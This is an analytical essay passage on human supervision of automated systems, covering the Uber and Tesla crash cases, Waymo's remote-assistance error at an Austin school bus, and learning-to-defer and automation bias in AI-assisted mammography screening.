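In March 2018, Uber was testing a self-driving Volvo in Tempe, Arizona, with one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over if necessary. While Vasquez was looking at her phone, the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

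The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving and, a few months before the crash, had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

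The Board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Vasquez bore some responsibility for the crash. Watching the road was her job, and the Board thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Elish's idea is still useful here, because Vasquez was the only one prosecutors charged, though she had no control over the braking, the classification or the size of the crew. A Tesla owner is in a weaker position in one respect, because Uber paid Vasquez to supervise its software, while owners in the US pay Tesla $99 a month for FSD and supervise it themselves.

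Imitation could make it harder to shift blame away from the supervisor. In Tempe, investigators could identify a design decision about pedestrians and ask who had made it. A fault in a network's driving may come from thousands of drivers and graders, none of whom chose it, so investigators would have to question the company that set the grading standard.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a Miami jury divided the blame for a 2019 crash between the driver and Tesla. The crash involved Autopilot and happened years before Tesla introduced the learned planner. According to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report, George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon,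 who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla had argued that McGee was entirely to blame, partly because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

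A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. A limit based on Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation would reduce the punitive damages to about $129 million. A limit based on the full compensation, about $129 million before the jury divided fault, would not reduce them.

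The parties disagree about whether a driver's recklessness excuses the manufacturer. A trade association told the court that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). Angulo and Benavides's estate, who hold Tesla partly responsible for McGee's inattention, reply that the jury had enough evidence to find that he was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

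A similar dispute concerns the effect on future products. The attorneys general say large punitive awards discourage useful innovation. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers argues that liability encourages companies to build safer products, according to Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*.

In November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict. According to Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash. The jury had concluded that both caused it.

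## Waymo's remote assistance and the Austin school bus

Waymo's robotaxis have nobody at the wheel, so no one on board can take over as a Tesla owner can. When the software has low confidence about a scene, it can request information or advice from a person in an office hundreds of miles away, which the industry calls remote assistance. This makes each car a consulting system. On 12 January 2026, one of these cars sent a question about a school bus in Austin, Texas, and acted on a wrong answer.

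### How a car asks for help

Much of the public information about these consultations comes from letters that seven companies wrote in early 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts. His office published them in one file, which opens with the reply from a driverless-truck company, Interiano's *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (2026), and also contains Waymo's. In Waymo's account, a consultation goes roughly like this:

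1. The software meets an ambiguous scene. It may ask for help even if it could confidently proceed.
2. The car sends images and a question, and the request goes to a free agent who has passed the tests for that type of request.
3. The software stays in control while it waits and keeps reassessing the scene. In the vast majority of cases, it resolves the question before anyone answers.
4. The agent answers the question or suggests a path, on average within "a matter of seconds".
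5. The software accepts or rejects the advice, and the agent becomes free for another car's request.

In one of Waymo's examples of the last step, an agent suggested a route and the software made the car wait until a cyclist had passed.

A Waymo car does not have to wait for a remote agent's answer, whereas a doubtful insurance claim waits for the clerk. The car's software makes the decision if the agent does nothing, but an answer from the agent may change it.

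According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. At that staffing level, agents work 11,760 hours a week, during which the cars provide more than 400,000 rides. Even without breaks, the agents could give each ride less than two minutes of attention on average. This supports Waymo's claim that nobody drives the cars remotely, but it does not show how often an agent's answer changes what a car does.

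A signal takes a median of 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US office, and 250 milliseconds if the office is abroad. A car at 35 miles per hour covers about four metres in 250 milliseconds, so the delay would matter a great deal if the agent were steering. When the car is stationary, the seconds the agent takes to look and answer matter more, because a child can step into the road in that time. The software therefore has to check the scene again when the answer arrives.

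### What happened on East Oltorf Street

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the incident from video in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms (hinged stop signs on the driver's side) extended. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and stay stopped. The road had no central divider, and the weather was clear.

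An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the lane to the Waymo car's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

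The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". The traffic moving past the bus may have made its signals seem inactive. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and a single "No" does not show which part the agent got wrong.

In September 2026, the NTSB's report was still preliminary and named no probable cause. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

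### A different fault from the December recall

A month before this incident, Waymo had filed a recall for a different fault involving school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the company programs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus wrongly calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

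Waymo links 12 citations to this fault, all from 25 September to 14 November 2025. By 17 November, it had installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars. In Waymo's account, the software made the mistake without advice from an agent.

The car on East Oltorf Street also stopped and then drove on, so footage from a camera on the bus would look the same in either case. An investigator needs the car's record of its exchange with the agent to tell the two faults apart, and Waymo keeps that record.

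The difference matters for the violations that came after the correction. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's school district had documented 23 incidents by late January, and that a spokesperson said they had continued after the recall. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. The agency will assess whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

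If agents' answers caused many of the later violations, changing how the software treats priority vehicles could not have prevented them. The NTSB's preliminary report describes an agent's answer for only one incident, on 12 January, which is poor evidence of how often agents' answers caused violations.

### How the answer replaced a correct stop

In the claims example, consulting the clerk helped because the clerk was right more often than the machine on unusual claims. Whether consulting the agent helped the Waymo car depends on how acting on the agent's answer compares with what the car would have done without one. The car had already stopped, and staying there was legal and safe. Since the signals were active, even a correct answer would only have kept it there.

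The two possible mistakes also differ in cost. A car that waits for a bus with its signals off causes a short delay, but a car that passes a bus with its signals on may hit a child. Letting the agent's answer decide is worthwhile only if:

needless waits avoided × cost of a wait > illegal passes caused × cost of a pass

In a hypothetical 1,000 cases, a car has stopped for a bus and sent this question. The signals are active in 900 cases and off in 100, and the agent is wrong 2% of the time in both groups. The agent therefore correctly releases the car 98 times and wrongly releases it 18 times. Asking is worthwhile only if an illegal pass is less than about five and a half times as bad as a needless wait, and few parents would agree that it is.

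Waymo says its software can reject advice. Part of the reason it accepted this answer may be what it checks for. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the software rejects suggested paths that are unsafe in current conditions. If the lane past the bus was clear, driving along it would pass a test for collisions, even though the law required the car to wait. To reject the "No", the software would have needed better evidence about the bus's signals than the agent had, and its question to the agent was about those signals.

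### Testing three remedies

A second agent could confirm any answer that would release a stopped car. Waymo could instead accept only answers that make a car more cautious, so that "Yes" could stop a moving car but "No" could not release a stopped one. The car could also reject any answer that conflicts with its sensor data. The table applies each remedy to the 1,000 invented occasions.

| Arrangement | Illegal passes | Needless waits |
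|---|---|---|
| One agent's answer decides | 18 | 2 |
| Two agents must both say "No", and their mistakes are unrelated | Fewer than 1 | 4 |
| Two agents must both say "No", and they share half of their mistakes | 9 | 3 |
| Answers can only add caution | 0 | 100 |
| Sensors veto half of the wrong "No" answers and no correct ones | 9 | 2 |

A second opinion works well if the first agent was careless, but much less well if the images were misleading, because both agents would probably see the same ones. It would at least take little of the agents' time. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Even 10,000 second opinions of 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours, less than 1% of the agents' weekly hours.

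The rule that answers can only add caution prevents every illegal pass in the example, but it also makes the question pointless for a car that has already stopped. Applying the rule everywhere would be dangerous, because a stationary car can be a hazard too. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, describe Waymo cars freezing and blocking traffic when a power failure in San Francisco put the traffic lights out. But a car waiting for a school bus can go once the bus retracts its stop arms or drives away. Waymo could apply the rule only to scenes like this one, where waiting does little harm and a wrong answer could kill someone. That seems to be the best of the three remedies for this question.

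A sensor veto is fast and needs no extra staff. But when a car consults an agent about whether a bus has active signals, its sensors probably could not determine this clearly, so the veto is likely to be weakest in those cases. It would work better with evidence from other sources. Koopman points out that online apps track school buses, and suggests that Waymo could have used them to keep its cars away. The same data could show that the yellow vehicle in front of a car is a school bus on its morning route, but not whether its lights are flashing.

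Waymo treats remote assistance as a remedy for other faults. After its cars drove into freeway construction zones, Waymo (2026) reported a correction that included making agents better able to help cars in those zones. This may be sensible, since a blocked lane doesn't clear after a short wait, as the road does when a school bus finishes its stop. But it also creates more situations where a wrong answer from an agent can do harm.

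### What Markey's office found

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, summarises the replies from Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Its first finding is that all seven refused to say how often their operators intervene.

Waymo argues that the raw number of requests would reveal little about its software, because the software resolves most of them before an agent answers. It also says that competitors could learn from the figures. The first argument is reasonable for the raw number, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions lead to human input that changes the vehicle's driving plan, and Waymo withheld that too. That proportion would exclude the requests Waymo considers uninformative and show how much the cars depend on people.

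Two of the other findings are that Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with operators overseas, in the Philippines, and the only one where a substantial share of operators lack a US driving licence. Waymo requires the agents in the Philippines to hold a Philippine licence and trains them in local road rules. Markey's office considers this inadequate and asks whether the agent in the school bus incident held a US licence. But the NTSB had reported that this agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing doesn't explain the mistake.

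The office also found that average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. A delay that would be alarming in remote driving may be harmless when a remote assistant is answering a question about a parked car.

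The fifth finding matters most for judging the design. Every company said that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office replies that the school bus incident casts doubt on this. The incident shows that such checks can fail, though one failure does not show that they usually do. The companies have not published how often their software rejects advice or how often it should have.

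Responding to the wider criticism, Peña told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that Waymo's agents "provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles", according to SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). Waymo has built a tool that lets US-based agents move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but says nobody has used it outside training.

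Tesla gives its robotaxi operators more control. They can change a vehicle's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it themselves. They can take over only when the vehicle is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. Tesla says this avoids waiting for someone to come and move a badly placed car.

In early 2026, a Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. A police officer got in and drove the car out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Direct remote control would have helped if the connection was good, but it would also have exposed the car to the delays that Waymo's design is meant to tolerate.

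Advising a vehicle is different from driving it, but an agent who only advises can still have a lot of influence. Although the agent in Novi did not control the steering or the accelerator, the decision to move depended on the agent's answer of "No".

### What happens to the answers afterwards

All seven companies say that they log remote assistance. Waymo records every interaction, audits the records regularly and replays real events to train its agents. In 2025, an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audited the programme and confirmed that it followed industry best practice. According to Waymo, the audit covered training, daily operations and whether the work counted as assistance or remote driving. Agents who follow all of these procedures can still make mistakes, such as misreading a bus.

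Motional is the most explicit about reusing the answers, saying that paths reviewed by its agents can become "high-confidence training data" and reduce the need for help in future. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share has since fallen to about 6%, which Motional credits to better software. These figures are shares of all interactions, so they do not measure any change in the total.

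A consulting system gradually turns into an imitating one when it is trained on the answers people give it, and its quality then depends on those answers. If a company trained its software on the exchange in Austin, the images of a bus with its stop arms out would carry an incorrect decision label, "no active signals". The bus's own cameras recorded the actual state of the signals, which could serve as an outcome label, but most questions to remote agents concern scenes that nobody else is filming. A company could reduce the risk by having a second person check a sample of answers before using any of them for training.

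### Who answers for the violation

The agent gave a wrong answer, the software acted on it, and Waymo had written the question and decided that one reply was enough. Of the three, the agent is the easiest to penalise. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining before the agent can handle live requests again. It also assesses agents on both speed and accuracy. An agent who loses certification for a hurried answer would fit Elish's description of a moral crumple zone, unless Waymo also examined its own part in the error.

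Waymo cannot consistently defend remote assistance by arguing that its agents only advise and also blame an agent for the violation. Peña told the senators that Waymo "is always in charge of the dynamic driving task", meaning the moment-to-moment work of driving. If so, the software decided to pass the bus, and Waymo has to answer for it.

A court could still divide the fault, as the Miami jury did between Tesla and George McGee. But McGee was a customer, whereas Waymo owns the cars, writes the software and trains the agents, so it would bear most of the fault itself. Vendors that supply agents overseas might bear some liability in other cases.

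In its request for information about the school bus incidents, NHTSA defined the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle" that contribute to its operation. That definition seems broad enough to cover the agents' screens and the wording of the questions. NHTSA's investigations can lead to recalls, while the NTSB can only make recommendations.

Austin's school district asked Waymo in November 2025 to stop running its cars while school buses were operating, and Waymo refused. Peña maintains that the cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. Human drivers illegally passed school buses more than 10,000 times a year in the district before the district reportedly reduced the number. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's rate of violations may be ten times worse than that of human drivers. To settle the question, Waymo would have to publish how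 many school buses its cars meet and how many they pass illegally.

Koopman argues that a person with dozens of these violations would probably have lost their licence. He suggests a points system for driverless vehicles that would force a company to stop operating after repeated offences. Waymo would receive points whether the software misjudged a bus by itself or acted on an agent's mistake, so the company would have a reason to correct both.

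## Mammography software that decides which scans need a radiologist

A Waymo car requests advice when its software has low confidence, but a person won't necessarily do better. In Austin, the car had correctly stopped for the school bus, and the agent gave the wrong answer. Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which developers train a system to compare its likely error with an expert's before deciding whether to hand a case over. Medical images suit this method because specialists are scarce and a biopsy can later show which diagnosis was right.

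### When to pass on a scan

In Mozannar and Sontag (2020), *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, the system has two parts. A classifier proposes an answer, and a rejector decides whether to use that answer or ask the expert. The rejector should ask the expert when:

model's expected error > expert's expected error + cost of asking

Suppose radiologists are wrong about 5% of scans of a certain kind, and a hospital sets the penalty for consulting a radiologist at 2 percentage points, meaning it would accept two extra errors in 100 scans to save its radiologists 100 readings. The threshold is then 7%. If the model has an 8% chance of being wrong about a scan, the scan goes to a radiologist, but if the chance is 6%, the software uses the model's result, even though a radiologist would be slightly more reliable.

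A program that defers to a radiologist whenever its confidence is low doesn't account for how often radiologists misread the same scans. If the model has a 30% chance of error on a blurred scan, but radiologists are wrong about such scans 35% of the time, deferring to them leads to more errors.

This simple version counts a missed cancer and a needless recall as equally bad. Mozannar and Sontag's general version gives each kind of mistake its own weight, which any real screening programme would need.

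To train the system, they add "defer" to the classifier's list of possible answers. The penalty on each training scan is:

−log *p*(true answer) − *r* × log *p*(defer)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to an option, and *r* is 1 if the radiologist read that scan correctly and 0 otherwise. The probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. Suppose that on some scans the model's best answer is right 92% of the time and the radiologist is right 95% of the time. The penalty is smallest when the model gives "defer" a probability of 0.95/1.95, or 49%, and its best answer 0.92/1.95, or 47%. "Defer" has the higher probability, so these scans go to the radiologist. This version leaves out the cost of asking, so it would also defer the scan with a 6% chance of error.

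### Why the two parts learn together

Mozannar and Sontag show that training the most accurate classifier possible and adding a rule for deferral afterwards can make poor use of the classifier's abilities, especially when it is small or is trained on little data.

Suppose radiologists always read scans of fatty breasts correctly but misread about 20% of scans of dense breasts, and a hospital has 600 fatty scans and 400 dense ones. A small model trained by itself on both kinds misreads about 15% of each. If the hospital then adds a deferral rule that sends the fatty scans to radiologists, the model makes about 60 errors on the dense ones. If the model and the rule are trained together, training can focus on dense scans, because radiologists will read the fatty ones anyway. If this lowers the model's error rate on dense scans to 5%, the total falls to 20 errors.

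The second model might do badly if tested alone on all 1,000 scans. A hospital that chose software by that test could therefore buy the model that works less well with its radiologists.

CoDoC, an early medical deferral system that Google researchers and their colleagues published in 2023, leaves an existing diagnostic model unchanged and learns from past cases which of the model's scores are more reliable than a clinician's opinion. A hospital could add such a system to purchased software that it cannot retrain. The developers tested CoDoC on cases that clinicians had already read, so they could not observe how clinicians would behave when the system chose their cases.

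### Coverage

Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides by itself. At 90% coverage, it defers about one case in ten. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice of choosing a target coverage and then using held-out cases to find the threshold that produces it. The choice of coverage indirectly sets how much a radiologist's time counts against the risk of an error. A hospital with few radiologists has to choose high coverage and so accept more errors that a radiologist would have avoided.

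The overall figure does not show which cases the model decides without a person. Pesenti and colleagues tried three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer of two classes made up 3.2% of the training images. At 90% coverage, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare class, compared with 10% of all cases. But if 1,000 new X-rays contained 32 of the rare class, the model would still decide more than half of those 32 on its own.

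### Biopsy results and radiologists' readings

For each training scan, developers need the image, the radiologist's reading and the correct diagnosis, usually from a biopsy. Hospitals have a reading for every scan, so developers may be tempted to treat it as the correct diagnosis and do without the biopsy.

The radiologist's estimated error would then be zero by definition. With a 2-point penalty for asking, the system would defer every scan on which it had more than a 2% chance of disagreeing with the radiologist. It could never learn, for example, that radiologists struggle with dense breasts.

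Biopsy data are incomplete too, because doctors usually take a biopsy only after somebody finds a scan suspicious. If every reader misses a cancer, the scan enters the data as healthy. This is the selective labels problem. In screening, researchers can partly correct for it because many missed cancers cause symptoms later. They count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round.

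### What the Swedish trial tested

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software decided which scans needed the second reader. A radiologist still read every scan, so MASAI's coverage, in the strict sense, was zero. The software ranked scans by their risk of cancer, and the researchers fixed the cut-off in advance. The software did not estimate how often radiologists would be wrong.

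*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which a computer randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women at four sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. The program also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or more, but the researchers told the radiologists to display these marks only after reading the scan themselves.

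For roughly the riskiest 1% of scans, radiologists were instructed to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Otherwise they decided as usual, and they could take difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

The program gave a score of 10 to 7.2% of the scans, so more than nine in ten had a single reader. The table combines these results with the interval cancer results that Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

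| | Reading with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

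Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. This is strong evidence because the trial was large and randomised and used biopsies and surgery to establish who had cancer.

### What the interval cancers show

The trial mainly tested whether giving most scans a single reader would miss more cancers. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 of every 1,000 in the other group. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the interval's upper end, an 18% increase, was within that limit.

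The result therefore shows that reading with AI is not much worse by this measure, but not that it is better, because the interval includes no difference. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces "fewer missed cancer cases", and ecancer, a medical news site, reports that the method "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. Both describe the trial's numbers correctly but treat the difference as more certain than it is.

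Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared before the next round of screening. That leaves about 65 additional cancers, though the comparison is rough because the two groups contained different women. Some of these cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and those women may benefit from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm, which would make them overdiagnoses. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring because those are especially likely to be harmless. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

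The exception was invasive lobular cancer, of which radiologists found 31 cases with AI and 40 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, and an earlier study does not suggest that the software gives these cancers low scores. But lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram, so a programme that adopts the method should keep counting them.

Cancer detection was also higher with AI in ordinary screening. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, it rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 scans in Denmark, and a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the improvement.

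### Radiologists who see a wrong rating

MASAI's researchers wanted the software's scores to influence the radiologists. They hoped a low score would make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm and a high score would make them look harder. This works only if the score is usually right and radiologists can still disagree with it when it is wrong.

Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when they should disagree, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating on the standard scale for breast images, and told them that the ratings came from an AI system. In fact, the researchers had chosen the ratings. The first ten were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports how often the radiologists gave the right rating themselves:

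| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. The problem is probably smaller in practice than in the table. Nearly a third of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, which Sánchez considers far above the error rate of software in clinical use. No patient's care depended on the answers. There was also no round without suggestions, so some of the 12 mammograms may have been harder.

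MASAI's radiologists were much more willing to disagree with the software. They recalled only 38.9% of the women whose scans were in the riskiest group, although they were told to recall all but the obvious false alarms. This may be partly because they were deciding whether an actual woman should come back for tests. It may also be because a mark on an image is easy to check by looking at the spot, whereas an overall rating doesn't show what it is based on.

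Radiologists find it harder to check the AI when it has left a cancer unmarked. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening radiologists read 60 examinations with and without AI marks. When the AI had missed a cancer, the radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it tested the error that matters most for MASAI's design. If the program gives a cancer a low score, one radiologist reads the scan instead of two, and that radiologist has seen the score. The interval cancer results suggest that the benefits elsewhere at least made up for such cases.

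### Doctors given wrong advice by a language model

Language models give doctors whole diagnoses in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which some of that advice was wrong. According to Sánchez, the trial involved 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult the model if they chose. The researchers inserted serious errors into the advice one group received for three of the cases, and left the other group's advice unaltered.

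The physicians who received the wrong advice reasoned less accurately, even though they had taken the course and did not have to consult the model. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without preventing it.

Doctors can also fail to benefit when the model is right. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without, a difference that could be chance, while GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, so doctors cannot easily tell good advice from bad, though the trial did not test this explanation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) studied suggestions made during live simulated consultations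 and also found a sign of overreliance.

People can follow advice too readily whether it comes from a machine or another person. In one experiment, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. A second radiologist who can see the first one's opinion may therefore add less protection than having two readers suggests.

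### How the choice of cases affects the expert

The deferral rule assumes that a radiologist's error on a scan depends only on the scan and the radiologist. If it also depends on which other scans the system has sent them, error rates measured before the system was in use will be wrong once it starts choosing the cases.

Pesenti and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with 226 members of the public, who sorted images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Each person saw 150 images that a deferral system had referred to people. For some participants, half the images showed smooth galaxies, while for others 90% or 10% did. Nobody learned which answers were right or how many galaxies of each kind to expect.

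People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was more common. They classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly when half of the images were smooth, 62% when 90% were, and 79% when smooth galaxies were rare. The overall effect of the mix was not statistically significant, probably because people gained on the rare kind what they lost on the common one. But most of the images were of the common kind, so average accuracy was about 65% in the two lopsided groups and 75% in the balanced group.

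The likely explanation is that people begin to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row, like a student on a multiple-choice exam who has answered "B" five times, doubts the sixth "B" and changes it. In the lopsided groups, the longer someone had given the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. Pesenti and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the main result and regard it as suggestive.

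Radiologists may react differently from the people in the galaxy study. Earlier research on airport and breast screening found that people miss rare targets more often than common ones, the opposite of the galaxy result. A radiologist also knows that nearly every mammogram is normal and is unlikely to be troubled by a long run of normal ones, whereas someone sorting galaxies for the first time may expect an even split. The galaxy study is better evidence that the mix of images affects people's judgments than of the direction of that effect in specialists.

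Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be lopsided. MASAI in effect did this by giving the radiologist a score for each scan that indicated roughly how likely cancer was.

### Experts who tire

An expert's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops. They correctly cleared 83% of the healthy scans in the early morning, but only 72% by late morning. If a radiologist's error rate rises from 5% to 8% over the morning, the threshold in the first example rises from 7% to 10%, and the model should itself classify the scan it would have deferred earlier.

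In their November 2026 paper, Mou and colleagues built a deferral system that makes this adjustment. It learns how an expert's accuracy usually changes over a session and, where possible, also uses whether the expert's recent answers were right. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over each day and partly recovered after breaks. AUROC, the chance that the system ranks a scan with a given finding above a scan without it, was 0.79 with ordinary learning to defer and 0.84 with the adjustment.

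The simulation favoured the new method because Mou and colleagues exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue to make the differences between methods easier to see. In a separate test, they replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled everyday images. The system's accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance.

Most of the benefit came from knowing how people's performance usually changes over time. When the system wasn't told whether recent answers were right, it lost at most 0.36 points on the everyday images. This is fortunate for screening, where biopsy results arrive long after a morning's session and an interval cancer may take two years to appear. But if the usual pattern is enough, a hospital could also use it to plan breaks or shorter sessions instead of having software take cases from tired radiologists.

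Mou and colleagues warn that a record of each expert's mistakes could be used to monitor staff. They also note that the model handles more cases itself when it estimates that the expert is less reliable, which leaves less human oversight if the model is wrong. Once a system has almost stopped consulting an expert, it also collects little evidence that the expert's performance has recovered.

Using AI may also gradually weaken experts' skills. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced software to spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before its introduction and 22.4% during the three months after. This is early evidence, since the patients or the season may have differed. If skills do fade,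 an expert who once had an error rate of 5% will make more errors, and a system that still assumes 5% will defer to that expert too often.

### Who answers for a scan with one reader

In MASAI, one radiologist read each low-scoring scan and made the final decision, unless that radiologist took the case to a meeting. If a cancer later turns out to have been visible on the scan, this radiologist is the obvious person to ask. The radiologist can explain why the scan looked normal, but the programme has to answer for the lack of a second reading, which depended on the software's score and the programme's cut-off. A radiologist who took all the blame would be in much the same position as the operators in Elish's account of moral crumple zones.

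Some programmes could not adopt this arrangement without changing their rules. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that many programmes, including Germany's, require two independent radiologists to read each scan. Omitting the second reader would break that rule, whatever score the software gave the scan.

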